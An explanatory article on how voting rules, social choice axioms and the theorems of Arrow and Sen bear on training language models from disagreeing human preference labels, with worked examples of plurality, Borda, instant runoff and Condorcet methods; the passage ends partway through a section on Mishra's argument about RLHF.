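# Voting rules and axioms for AI alignment: what computational social choice offers when people disagree about how a model should behave

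## What does training a model on human preferences have to do with voting?

Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how a group can turn its members' differing preferences into one decision. The field mainly studies voting rules, which take a profile (the list of every voter's ranking of the alternatives) and return a winner, a collective ranking or a probability distribution over the alternatives. To compare rules, theorists write axioms, which are exact statements of properties a rule might have in every case, such as counting all voters equally. They then prove which rules satisfy which axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces the subject to the eighteenth-century Frenchmen Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda, and its modern form to the economist Kenneth Arrow, who published his main theorem in 1951.

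AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to act in line with human intentions and values. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots, developers do much of this work by showing people two answers to the same request and asking which is better. People disagree, but training has to produce one model, so it has to combine their judgments. Any fixed procedure for combining judgments is in effect a voting rule, even if nobody chose it for that purpose.

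### How a model learns from comparisons

The usual way to train a model on human preferences is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, developed the core of the method on simulated robots and Atari games. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment supplies a reward, a number that measures how well the system is doing. Here, a person instead compared two short stretches of behaviour and picked the better one, and the system estimated a reward from many such choices. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used the method at OpenAI to turn the language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which was much better at doing what users asked.

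The process starts with a model, called the reference model, that has already learned from example answers written by people. Like any language model, it is a policy, which means it assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The model generates several responses to each prompt, and annotators compare them. In the simplest set-up, an annotator picks one of two responses. OpenAI's annotators ranked four to nine responses at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per ranking, and the dataset covered about 33,000 prompts.

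Next the developers fit a reward model, a function $r(x,y)$ that gives each response a single number. The scores have to account for the annotators' choices, and the link between the two is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Only the difference between two scores matters. Equal scores mean a coin toss, a lead of 1 means that the higher-scoring response wins about 73 per cent of comparisons, and a lead of 2 means about 88 per cent. Write $y_w$ for the response that the annotator chose and $y_l$ for the other. The developers look for the scores that minimise the logistic loss

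$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big],$$

which are also the scores under which the recorded choices were most probable.

In the last step, reinforcement learning changes the policy so that its responses score highly:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The second term is the KL penalty, a cost that grows as the new policy's probabilities move away from those of the reference model, and $\beta$ sets its price. Without it the policy would drift towards kinds of text on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or collapse onto one high-scoring answer. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the whole sequence in this notation, along with the known solution to the last step:

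$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then rescales the results to sum to 1. When $\beta$ is small, even a modest lead in score shifts a lot of probability to the higher-scoring response.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, uses this solution to train the policy directly with the same logistic loss, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Constitutional methods, which go back to *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), replace human labels about harmful content with the judgments of a language model that applies a short written list of principles.

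### Mistakes and disputes look alike in the data

The annotators who trained InstructGPT agreed with each other on 72.6 per cent of comparisons. On the rest, the model could not follow everyone's choice. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that standard RLHF methods assume a true reward function exists and that human preferences reflect it, up to noise. Under that assumption, annotators are interchangeable and a minority label is a measurement error.

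Overriding the minority is sometimes right. Suppose 100 annotators compare two answers about the year in which a treaty was signed, and 60 pick the correct one. If each annotator has an independent 60 per cent chance of being right, a majority of three is right about 65 per cent of the time and a majority of 101 about 98 per cent. This result, known as Condorcet's jury theorem, is a good reason to let the 60 override the 40, who lose nothing they would want to keep. But the theorem assumes that annotators are more likely to be right than wrong and that their errors are independent. If a popular misconception pushes each annotator's chance below one half, adding annotators makes the wrong answer more likely to win. Errors can also depend on working conditions. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook on learning from preferences, warns that the quality of labels may fall over a long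 session as annotators tire.

Now suppose the prompt asks for a joke about a religion. Sixty annotators prefer the response that tells one, and 40 prefer a polite refusal. Nobody has misread anything, and the question has no factually correct answer, so a thousand more annotators from the same population would only measure the split more precisely.

Both datasets have 60 labels one way and 40 the other, so they produce the same reward model. A 60 per cent win rate corresponds to a reward difference of $\log(60/40)$, or about 0.41. If the reference model gave the two responses equal probability, the trained model tells the joke 60 per cent of the time with $\beta = 1$. With $\beta = 0.1$ it does so 98 per cent of the time, and the 40 people who wanted a refusal get one in about one conversation in sixty. This sharpening is welcome for the treaty, but for the joke, choosing $\beta$ means deciding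 whose view prevails, and the person who set it may have been thinking only about training stability.

An agreement rate alone cannot show a developer whether annotators' disagreements are noise or disputes over values. The 72.6 per cent rate would result if every pair of responses divided annotators about 84 to 16, which looks like ordinary noise. It would also result if they were unanimous on a little under half of the pairs and evenly divided on the rest, some of which could well be disputes over values. Ouyang and colleagues checked whether their result depended on particular annotators. Reward models trained on four fifths of the group predicted the choices of the remaining fifth 69.6 per cent of the time, against 72.4 per cent for the annotators in the training set. The drop is small, but all the annotators had passed the same screening test. Ouyang and colleagues describe the outcome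 as alignment to a specific group, mostly their annotators and researchers, and leave open how such models behave where people disagree about what the models should do.

### Voters, alternatives and ballots

To bring voting theory to bear, one has to say who is voting and on what, and model training allows several answers.

| Setting | Voters | Alternatives | Ballot | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
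| Election | Citizens | Candidates | A ranking or a single name | A winner |
| Reward training | Annotators | Responses to a prompt | Choices between pairs of responses | A score for any response, and through it a policy |
| Writing a constitution | Users or the public | Candidate principles | Votes on the principles | A list of principles |
| Applying a constitution | The principles | Responses to a prompt | Each principle's ordering of the responses | One overall rating per response |
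| Choosing between models | Users | Whole policies | Preferences between the policies' responses | A policy, or a mixture of several |

Principles can also be treated as voters, odd as that may seem. Conitzer and colleagues compare them to the virtues by which philosophers of science judge theories, where simplicity may favour one theory and accuracy another. In the case of the joke, a principle of helpfulness would rank the joke above the refusal, and a principle of avoiding insult would do the reverse. The developer again has to combine rankings, even without human annotators.

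Choosing the human voters needs as much thought. A chatbot affects millions of people, but OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through Upwork and Scale AI, and over 96 per cent of the data was in English. Even a perfectly fair voting rule would not make those contractors representative of everyone the chatbot affects. Conitzer and colleagues suggest borrowing from the methods used to select citizens' assemblies, so that a small panel resembles the population it represents.

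Even with a good panel, training differs from an election in ways that matter for the theorems. An election has a fixed list of candidates, but a prompt has far too many possible responses to list. A vocabulary of 10,000 words gives $10^{80}$ strings of twenty words, and the annotators see only a handful of them. Theorists often assume that every voter ranks every alternative, while in RLHF each annotator sees few responses and few annotators see any given response. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, add that a reward model must score any new candidate as well as the present ones. They treat a prompt together with its response as a single alternative because one reward function has to cover all prompts.

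Training therefore has to solve two problems, combining the preferences of people who disagree and extending the result to text that nobody has judged. Dai and Fleisig observed in 2024 that RLHF researchers had worked almost exclusively on the second. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, add that the reward model, unlike the outcome of an election, is only an intermediate product, and that a reward model with good properties can still lead to a policy without them.

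### Where the research came from

Proposals to join the two fields predate today's chatbots. Halpern and colleagues cite a 2017 paper by Vincent Conitzer, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and others on frameworks for moral decisions by machines, a 2018 chapter by Mahendra Prasad on social choice and value alignment, and an article by Seth Baum on the ethics of social choice in AI, published in print in 2020. RLHF gave researchers a specific method to apply the idea to, because it already combined people's preferences on a large scale. In 2023 Abhilash Mishra applied Arrow's theorem to RLHF, and Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues connected ordinary reward training with the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule.

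A 2024 position paper by Conitzer and colleagues came out of a December 2023 workshop in Berkeley on social choice for AI ethics and safety. They noted that researchers in computational social choice had held a regular workshop since 2006 but had done little work on aligning modern AI systems. They argued that developers should decide openly who gives feedback, what form it takes, and what rule determines how it counts. Dai and Fleisig, writing at the same time, were more selective about which parts of social choice theory apply. For instance, an axiom about picking a single winner has no clear meaning when the output is a score for every possible text. By June 2026, when Halpern and colleagues published their survey, researchers had proved theorems about the training methods themselves.

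### Two alternatives, and then three

Those theorems build on a classical result about the simplest case, a choice between two alternatives. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- **Universal domain:** the rule gives a result for every possible combination of votes.
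- **Anonymity:** if voters trade votes with one another, the result stays the same.
- **Neutrality:** if every voter switches sides, the result switches too.
- **Positive responsiveness:** a vote that moves towards an alternative never hurts it, and if the result was a tie, that one vote breaks the tie in its favour.

With 100 voters, anonymity means that only the number of votes on each side can matter. A 50 to 50 split must be a tie, because if A won, neutrality would require B to win once everyone switched sides, and the count would still be 50 to 50. By positive responsiveness, one more vote for A then makes A the winner, and further votes for A keep A the winner.

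Rejecting majority rule here means rejecting at least one of the conditions. Giving some annotators more weight breaks anonymity. Keeping a model's present behaviour unless two thirds want a change breaks neutrality, though this can be reasonable, as with the presumption of innocence in a jury trial. The KL penalty has a similar effect, because when annotators split evenly, the two scores are equal and the trained policy keeps the reference model's odds.

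May's conditions don't account for how much people care. If 60 people each gain one unit from the joke and 40 each lose three, majority rule produces a total gain of 60 and a total loss of 120. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey showed that total utility is greatest when each vote is weighted in proportion to the voter's stake. But someone who wants equal votes and knows only how many people prefer each option has little reason to use a rule other than majority rule.

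Goodin and List (2004) note in *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule* that people often cite May's theorem as a general argument for majority rule, although it concerns decisions between two options. With three options, majority rule can fail to produce a winner. Suppose the chatbot can respond to the request for a joke with a sharp joke (A), a mild one (B) or a refusal (C). A third of the annotators want the sharpest joke they can get, so they rank the responses A, B, C. Another third like the mild joke and prefer a refusal to the sharp one, so they rank them B, C, A. The last third want a refusal but prefer the sharp joke to the mild one because it is funnier, so they rank them C, A, B.

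Each of these people has consistent preferences, yet two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Whichever response the model gives, two thirds would prefer a particular other one. No reward model can reproduce this pattern either, since A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. A rule for three or more alternatives must use more than head-to-head majorities, and by Arrow's theorem no such rule satisfies every axiom one would like. Plurality voting, the Borda count and elimination in rounds are all equivalent to majority rule when there are two alternatives, but with three they can pick different winners from the same ballots.

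## What do the main voting rules do, and why do they disagree?

Conitzer and colleagues give a small set of ballots on which three well-known rules produce three different winners. Suppose 23 annotators each rank three responses to the same prompt, and their rankings come out like this:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
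| 2 | C | B | A |

Some voting rules give points for positions on the ballot, some eliminate alternatives in rounds, and some compare alternatives two at a time. They disagree mostly because each kind leaves out different information from the ballots.

### Points for positions

Plurality voting counts only first places. B has 9, A has 8 and C has 6, so B wins even though well under half of the annotators ranked it first. The Borda count uses the whole ballot, giving an alternative one point for each alternative that a voter ranks below it. Here that means 2 points for a first place, 1 for a second and 0 for a last. C has 6 first places and 13 second places, for 25 points. B has 9 and 6, for 24 points, and A has 8 and 4, for 20, so C wins.

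Plurality and Borda are both positional scoring rules, meaning that each position on a ballot carries a fixed number of points. If a first place is worth 1 and a last place 0, only the value $s$ of a second place remains open, and the totals are

$$A: 8+4s \qquad B: 9+6s \qquad C: 6+13s$$

C overtakes B once $s$ exceeds 3/7, so B wins under plurality, which sets $s$ at 0, and C wins under Borda, which sets it at 1/2. The veto rule elects the alternative with the fewest last places, which is equivalent to setting $s$ at 1. C then wins with 19 points to 15 for B and 12 for A. A cannot win at any value of $s$, because B has more first places and more second places. The rankings alone can't determine how much a second place should be worth, since a voter may like the second response almost as much as the first or hardly more than the last.

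Under approval voting, each voter marks every alternative he or she finds acceptable, and the one with the most marks wins. *Approval-Based Elections and Distortion of Voting Rules* (2019) therefore treats it separately from the rules that take rankings. The rankings on the 23 ballots don't determine the approval winner, because they don't record where each annotator draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable. If all the annotators approve only their favourite, B wins, as under plurality. If they all approve their top two, C wins with 19 approvals. If only the four who rank C, A, B approve a second response, A wins with 12 approvals to 9 for B and 6 for C.

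### Elimination in rounds

Instant runoff, which Americans usually call ranked-choice voting, is the single-winner form of the single transferable vote. The alternative with the fewest first places drops out, each of its ballots passes to the next remaining alternative on it, and the process repeats until one is left. Here C drops out first, with 6 first places. Four of its ballots pass to A and two to B, and A wins by 12 to 11. Ranking the alternatives by how long they survive gives A, B, C, the reverse of Borda's order.

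Instant runoff counts a voter's second choice only after their first choice has been eliminated. The nine annotators who put B first all prefer C to A, but B remains until the last round, so instant runoff never counts that preference. A wins even though 15 of the 23 annotators prefer C to A.

The same thing can happen to an alternative that would beat every rival one-on-one. *Split Cycle* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) discusses a simplified version of the 2009 election for mayor of Burlington, Vermont. Out of every 100 voters, 37 rank the Republican first, the Democrat second and the Progressive third; 29 rank them Democrat, Progressive, Republican; and 34 rank them Progressive, Democrat, Republican. The Democrat would beat the Progressive by 66 to 34 and the Republican by 63 to 37. But the Democrat has the fewest first places and is eliminated first, after which the Progressive beats the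 Republican. If the Republican had not run, the Democrat would have won.

### Majority comparisons and Condorcet's paradox

The remaining rules start from head-to-head votes. Twelve annotators rank A above B and 11 rank B above A, so A beats B by 12 to 11. In the same way B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. Subtracting the votes against from the votes for gives the majority margins:

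| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Sum of margins | Worst margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | +1 | −7 | −6 | −7 |
| B | −1 | – | +3 | +2 | −1 |
| C | +7 | −3 | – | +4 | −3 |

A Condorcet winner is an alternative with a positive margin against every other alternative. There is no Condorcet winner here because the majorities form a cycle, as they did over the joke about religion. Such a cycle can occur even when every voter's own ranking is consistent, which is known as Condorcet's paradox.

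The paradox is possible because different people make up the three majorities. Only the four annotators who rank A, B, C belong to both the majority for A over B and the majority for B over C. They also prefer A to C, but the 15 who prefer C outvote them. More generally, a consistent voter can agree with at most two of the three majority preferences in such a cycle. Twenty-three voters can therefore supply up to 46 agreements, while three bare majorities of 12 need only 36. Holliday and Pacuit cite a stronger result, a 1987 theorem by Debord that consistent voters can produce any pattern of majority margins, as long as the margins are all odd or all even.

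Holding the head-to-head votes one after another and dropping the loser each time produces a winner even when there is a cycle. *Determining Possible and Necessary Winners Given Partial Orders* (2014) lists this procedure among the common voting rules as "voting trees". If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the alternative that enters last wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the winner. When A meets B first, A wins that vote and then loses to C. Starting with B against C makes A the winner, and starting with C against A makes B the winner.

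The following rules treat all the alternatives alike:

- **Copeland** elects the alternative that wins the most head-to-head votes. Each of the three wins one, so they tie. A one-vote victory counts for as much as a seven-vote victory.
- **Minimax** elects the alternative whose worst defeat is smallest. A's worst defeat is by 7 votes, C's is by 3 and B's is by 1, so B wins.
- **Ranked pairs** goes through the majority verdicts from the largest margin to the smallest and accepts each one unless it would complete a cycle with those already accepted. It accepts C over A, then B over C. The last verdict, A over B, would complete the cycle, so the collective ranking is B, C, A.
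- **Kemeny** considers every possible ranking and picks the one that agrees with the voters on the most pairwise comparisons. Each of the 23 voters makes three comparisons, 69 in all. The ranking B, C, A agrees with 39 of them (13 + 11 + 15), C, A, B agrees with 37, and the other four agree with fewer.

The Schulze method compares chains of victories. The strength of a chain is its smallest margin, and one alternative is ahead of another if the strongest chain from the first to the second is stronger than the strongest chain back. B reaches A through C with a strength of 3, while A reaches B directly with a strength of 1, so B is ahead of A. B is also ahead of C, because B beats C directly with a strength of 3 and C's chain back through A has a strength of only 1, so B wins again. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) lists the Debian software project and the Wikimedia Foundation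 among the organisations that have used the method.

Split Cycle, Holliday and Pacuit's own proposal, finds the smallest victory in each cycle and then discards all of these victories. Every alternative with no remaining defeats is a winner. Here the rule discards A's one-vote victory over B, which leaves B undefeated.

All these rules except Copeland elect B, because each in effect keeps the two larger majorities and overrides the smallest. Other rules, such as maximal lotteries, respond to a cycle with a lottery, but a deterministic rule has to override some majority or declare a tie.

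The table of margins also shows why Borda elects C. An alternative's Borda score rises and falls with its sum of margins, and C has the highest sum. Its seven-vote win over A outweighs its three-vote loss to B. Minimax counts only each alternative's worst defeat, so a win can't make up for a loss, and it elects B, whose worst defeat is the smallest. There is some reason to prefer minimax if one thinks of a defeat as a complaint from a majority, and Borda if one thinks of votes as rough measures of overall support.

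### More than three alternatives

With three alternatives and no tied margins, minimax, ranked pairs, Kemeny, Schulze and Split Cycle always choose the same winner, because there can be only one majority cycle and all five rules in effect disregard its narrowest defeat. With four or more alternatives, they can choose different winners. Schulze constructs an example with six alternatives and 97 voters in which minimax, ranked pairs, river (a variant of ranked pairs) and his own method elect four different winners.

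Minimax has the most awkward failure, since it can elect an alternative that loses every head-to-head vote. Suppose A, B and C form a cycle in which every margin is larger than 3, and D loses to each of them by a single vote. D's worst defeat is the smallest, so minimax elects D. Holliday and Pacuit object that the disagreement among A, B and C is no reason to doubt the clear verdict against D.

Another objection to the Schulze method is that a chain of majority victories running from A through F and E to D can eliminate D even if no majority prefers A to D. D's supporters would then have to accept that D lost because of how A compares with E and F, although neither E nor F defeats D in Schulze's sense. Split Cycle avoids this by requiring a direct majority for every defeat, but it leaves several winners more often, so a further tie-break has to choose among them.

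These disputes don't arise in most elections. Schulze reports simulations by Wright in which the Schulze method and minimax chose the same winner in 99.7 per cent of elections with four alternatives and 98.9 per cent with seven. Schulze and ranked pairs agreed in 98.5 and 90.0 per cent. One would expect high agreement if many of the simulated elections had a Condorcet winner, since all three rules elect such a winner. When Schulze simulated only cases in which one cycle ran through all the alternatives, his method agreed with ranked pairs 87 per cent of the time with four alternatives and 70 per cent with seven. The choice among these three rules therefore matters mainly when cycles are common, whereas plurality, instant runoff and Borda can reject an alternative that would beat every other one head to head.

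### Which rules can work from pairs

RLHF data are mostly comparisons between two responses, made by different people. Anyone who wants to apply a voting rule to them therefore has to check whether the rule can be computed from pairwise totals, meaning the number of voters who prefer each response in every pair.

All the rules based on majority comparisons can be computed from pairwise comparisons alone. Borda can too, although its definition refers to positions. On each ballot, an alternative gets one point for every alternative ranked below it, which is the same as one point for every pairwise comparison it wins. A's score of 20 is therefore its 12 votes against B plus its 8 against C. *Aggregation* gives "soft Copeland score" as another name for the Borda score. Copeland counts the head-to-head contests an alternative wins, while Borda counts the votes it receives in them.

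A developer who has only the pairwise totals can't always determine who wins under plurality or instant runoff, because different sets of rankings can produce the same totals. Suppose three of the annotators who rank B, C, A and three of those who rank A, C, B are replaced by three who rank A, B, C and three who rank C, B, A. The pairwise totals stay the same, because both groups of six consist of opposite rankings, and two opposite rankings add one vote to each side of every pair. But C now has 9 first places, A has 8 and B has 6, so plurality elects C instead of B. Under instant runoff, B drops out, its six ballots pass to C, and C wins by 15 to 8, where A used to win.

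Asking about larger groups of responses doesn't solve the problem unless each group includes every alternative. Halpern, Hossain and Tucker-Foltz (2024), in *Computing Voting Rules with Elicited Incomplete Votes*, imagine a developer who can ask about any group of alternatives smaller than the full set and learn exactly what share of the population holds each ranking of that group. With $m$ alternatives, even asking about every group of $m-1$ may not reveal which alternative has the most first-place votes. In the worst case, no method of choosing does better than picking an alternative at random. The same holds for instant runoff. Real annotation data are noisier than these answers, so the obstacle is at least as great in practice.

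The same paper shows which positional scoring rules a developer can compute from comparisons of responses in groups of each size. For groups of two, the Borda count is essentially the only one. Each pair has only a winner and a loser, so every win adds the same number of points, and a response gains that number for each place it moves up a ballot. Plurality gives points only for first place, so no scoring of separate pairs can reproduce it.

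Halpern and colleagues prove that, even for Borda, the number of pairs a developer must ask about grows in the worst case with the square of the number of alternatives. This holds even for a randomised procedure that only has to beat blind guessing by a fixed amount. Nine responses make 36 pairs, and a thousand make 499,500. A pair is also informative about the population only if several people judge it. If a single annotator judges each pair, every margin is one vote, so ranked pairs and minimax cannot rank majorities by size.

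A developer can avoid the limits on plurality and instant runoff by having many people rank the same short list, like the ones InstructGPT's annotators ranked, but the result would hold only for that list.

### How the rules compare on six axioms

Worked examples show that rules disagree, but someone choosing a rule will want to know how it behaves on all possible ballots. Six axioms cover most of what people ask for:

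- **Condorcet consistency:** if there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only winner.
- **Pareto optimality:** if every voter prefers x to y, then y does not win.
- **Monotonicity:** if some voters move the winner up their ballots and change nothing else, it still wins.
- **Clone independence:** adding or removing a clone, an alternative that every voter ranks next to a very similar one, makes no difference to whether any of the other alternatives wins.
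- **Participation:** if x is winning and some extra voters who prefer x to y turn up, the winner does not change to y.
- **Reinforcement:** if two separate groups of voters elect the same alternative, the combined group elects it too.

| Rule | Condorcet | Pareto | Monotonicity | Clones | Participation | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
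| Borda | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Instant runoff | no | yes | no | yes | no | no |
| Copeland | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Minimax | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| Ranked pairs | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Schulze | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Kemeny | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |

The first five columns follow a larger comparison by Schulze. Holliday and Pacuit published another, and all three have an interest in the result because their own rules are among those compared. Each comparison includes at least one criterion that favours its author's rule. Only the Schulze method passes one of Schulze's criteria, while Holliday and Pacuit include immunity to spoilers, which both Schulze and ranked pairs fail. But the two comparisons agree on Condorcet consistency, monotonicity and clones for every rule they share. The one qualification is that ranked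 pairs needs a careful tie-breaking procedure to be fully independent of clones.

Clones matter for chatbots because a model asked for several answers will often produce paraphrases. Suppose that in the 23-voter example the model also produces B′, a slightly worse version of B, and every annotator ranks it directly below B. B gains a point from each of the 23 ballots. The Borda scores become 47 for B, 35 for C, 32 for A and 24 for B′, so B wins instead of C. Under plurality, a clone can hurt the original answer. If the nine annotators who favour B split five to four between B and an equally good paraphrase, A wins with eight votes.

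Instant runoff handles clones well, because when one of two paraphrases is eliminated, its ballots pass to the other, but it can make an option lose because some voters ranked it higher. Suppose that 6 voters rank A > B > C, 5 rank C > A > B, 4 rank B > C > A, and 2 rank B > A > C. C drops out first and A beats B by 11 to 6. If the last two voters move A to the top of their ballots, B drops out instead of C, its four remaining ballots pass to C, and C beats A by 9 to 8.

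The original 23 ballots show two more of these faults. Under instant runoff A wins, although eleven annotators rank it last. If four of the nine who rank B, C, A had not voted, B would have had only 5 first places and been eliminated first, and C would then have beaten A by 11 to 8. By voting, the four get their last choice instead of their second, which is a failure of participation.

Splitting the same ballots into two batches shows a failure of reinforcement. The first batch contains 3 rankings of C, A, B, 3 of B, C, A and 2 of A, B, C. A drops out and B beats C by 5 to 3. In the second batch, which contains the remaining 15 ballots, C drops out and B beats A by 8 to 7. Each batch elects B, but the two together elect A, so a developer who checked the winner batch by batch would have no warning that the combined result differs.

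Plurality, Borda and approval voting satisfy reinforcement because they only add up points, so an alternative with the highest total in each group has the highest total overall. All the Condorcet-consistent rules fail it when the output is a winner rather than a ranking. Kemeny satisfies a version for whole rankings, which requires that if two groups arrive at the same collective ranking, the combined group does too.

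Participation is more contentious. Every Condorcet-consistent rule in the table fails it, and the economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that rules of this kind must fail it if they always name a single winner. Holliday and Pacuit think the axiom is too strong. Extra voters who prefer x to y may rank some third alternative above x, and if that alternative then beats x, a change of winner is a reasonable response to their votes. They replace participation with two weaker requirements. Extra voters who rank the winner first should never make it lose, and extra voters who rank a losing alternative last should never make it win. Split Cycle and minimax meet both. Schulze and ranked pairs meet neither, and instant runoff meets only the first, as the example of the four annotators who rank A last showed. The argument is persuasive as a defense of the rule's logic, but some voters would still get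 a better result by staying at home.

### The cost of finding the winner

A computer can find the winner quickly under most of these rules. Plurality, Borda, instant runoff, Copeland, minimax, ranked pairs and Schulze all run in polynomial time, so the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of alternatives and voters. Schulze timed three of them on a laptop, starting from the pairwise results of a million simulated elections. With 50 alternatives, minimax took 2.6 seconds for all million elections, the Schulze rule took 14 seconds and ranked pairs took 134 seconds. With 200 alternatives, ranked pairs took about 73 minutes, or about four thousandths of a second per election.

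Kemeny is the exception, because finding its best ranking is NP-hard. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method that always works, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Three alternatives have 6 possible rankings, ten have about 3.6 million, and twenty have more than two billion billion. Better algorithms avoid checking every ranking, but their running time still grows exponentially in the worst case. For nine responses, a computer can simply check all 362,880 rankings.

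## What do the impossibility theorems prove, and do they bind model training?

None of the eight rules in the comparison satisfies all six axioms, but this leaves open whether some other rule does. An impossibility theorem proves that no rule, known or unknown, satisfies a certain set of axioms. For example, *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) states that with two voters and two alternatives, no rule can treat the voters alike, treat the alternatives alike and always name a single winner. This follows from the earlier argument that a 50 to 50 split must be a tie.

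Arrow's theorem is more surprising, because it asks for much less than equal treatment.

### Arrow's theorem

Arrow considered procedures that take a ranking from every voter, with ties allowed, and return a collective ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their modern form:

- **Universal domain:** the procedure returns a result for every possible combination of rankings.
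- **Social ordering:** the result is complete, meaning that it compares every pair of alternatives, and transitive, meaning that if x is at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, then x is at least as high as z. Ties are allowed, but cycles are not.
- **Pareto:** if every voter strictly prefers x to y, the collective ranking puts x above y.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA):** the collective order of x and y depends only on how each voter orders x and y.
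- **No dictator:** there is no voter whose strict preferences the collective ranking always follows, whatever the others want.

With three or more alternatives and a finite number of voters, no procedure meets all five.

IIA is the condition that most voting rules fail. On the 23 ballots used earlier, C beats B under the Borda count by 25 points to 24. Suppose two of the nine annotators who rank B, C, A move A up to second place. C falls to 23 points and B wins, although nobody has changed how they rank B against C. Arrow explained the condition with a candidate who dies after the vote, which has caused some confusion because IIA is strictly about voters changing their rankings while the list of alternatives stays the same.

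Any four of Arrow's five conditions are compatible. Borda meets all but IIA, and pairwise majority voting meets all but social ordering, because it can produce cycles. A procedure that ignores the voters and always returns the same ranking fails only Pareto, and one that copies a single annotator's ranking fails only non-dictatorship. If the voters' rankings are similar enough in structure, majority voting meets every condition except universal domain.

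### The proof

The usual proof assumes the first four conditions and shows that some voter must be a dictator. *The connection between Arrow theorem and Sperner lemma* (Miku, 2022) divides it into two lemmas, one about extending a group's power and one about shrinking the group. A group is decisive for x over y if the collective ranking puts x above y whenever all the group's members do, however everyone else ranks them.

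**A group with power over one pair has power over every pair.** Suppose the collective ranking puts a above b whenever everyone in a group G prefers a to b and everyone else prefers b to a. Now take a third alternative c and any set of ballots on which everyone in G prefers a to c. Change only the position of b, so that G's members rank a above b and b above c, while everyone else ranks b above both a and c.

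The rule ranks a above b, as G prefers. Everyone prefers b to c, so the rule ranks b above c by Pareto, and a above c by transitivity. Moving b didn't change anyone's order of a and c, so by IIA the rule must also rank a above c on the original ballots. G is therefore decisive for a over c.

A similar argument, in which G's members rank c, a, b and everyone else puts a below both b and c, shows that G is decisive for c over b. Repeating the two arguments with other alternatives shows that G is decisive for every pair.

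**A decisive group of two or more contains a smaller decisive group.** Split the group into two parts, G₁ and G₂, and consider these ballots:

| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | a | b | c |
| G₂ | b | c | a |
| Everyone else | c | a | b |

This is the same pattern as in the dispute over the joke. The whole group prefers b to c, so b is above c. If a is also above c, G₁ has prevailed over everyone else on that pair, and by the first lemma it is decisive for every pair. If a is not above c, b must be above a. Only G₂ prefers b to a, so by the same lemma it is decisive for every pair.

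By Pareto, the group of all voters is decisive. Applying the second lemma repeatedly shrinks this group to a single voter, who is a dictator. With 40 annotators, this takes at most six rounds if each round halves the group.

Without IIA, the first lemma's result about a and c would hold only for ballots with b in the chosen position.

### Sen's liberal paradox

In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen proved a second theorem, about personal rights. In his example, there are two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Either Prude reads it, Lewd reads it, or nobody does. Prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than have Lewd read it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, and would rather read it himself than have nobody read it.

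| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

A liberal would give each man the right to decide whether he reads the book. Prude would rather nobody read it than read it himself, so his right rules out "Prude reads it". Lewd would rather read it himself than have nobody read it, so his right rules out "Nobody reads it". But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so the Pareto principle rules out "Lewd reads it", and no outcome is left.

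Sen's condition of minimal liberalism requires only that at least two people each get to decide between one pair of alternatives. He proved that no rule with a universal domain satisfies both minimal liberalism and Pareto. *Single-crossing dominance* (2019) gives a version with four alternatives, in which each person's pair might differ only in the colour of that person's own wallpaper. Sen's theorem doesn't assume IIA, and it applies even to a rule that only picks a best outcome.

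### Mishra's argument about RLHF

Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applied both theorems to RLHF. He treats the annotators as voters and stretches of dialogue as the alternatives. He also assumes the annotators are representative of the users, so that bad sampling can't explain any problem.

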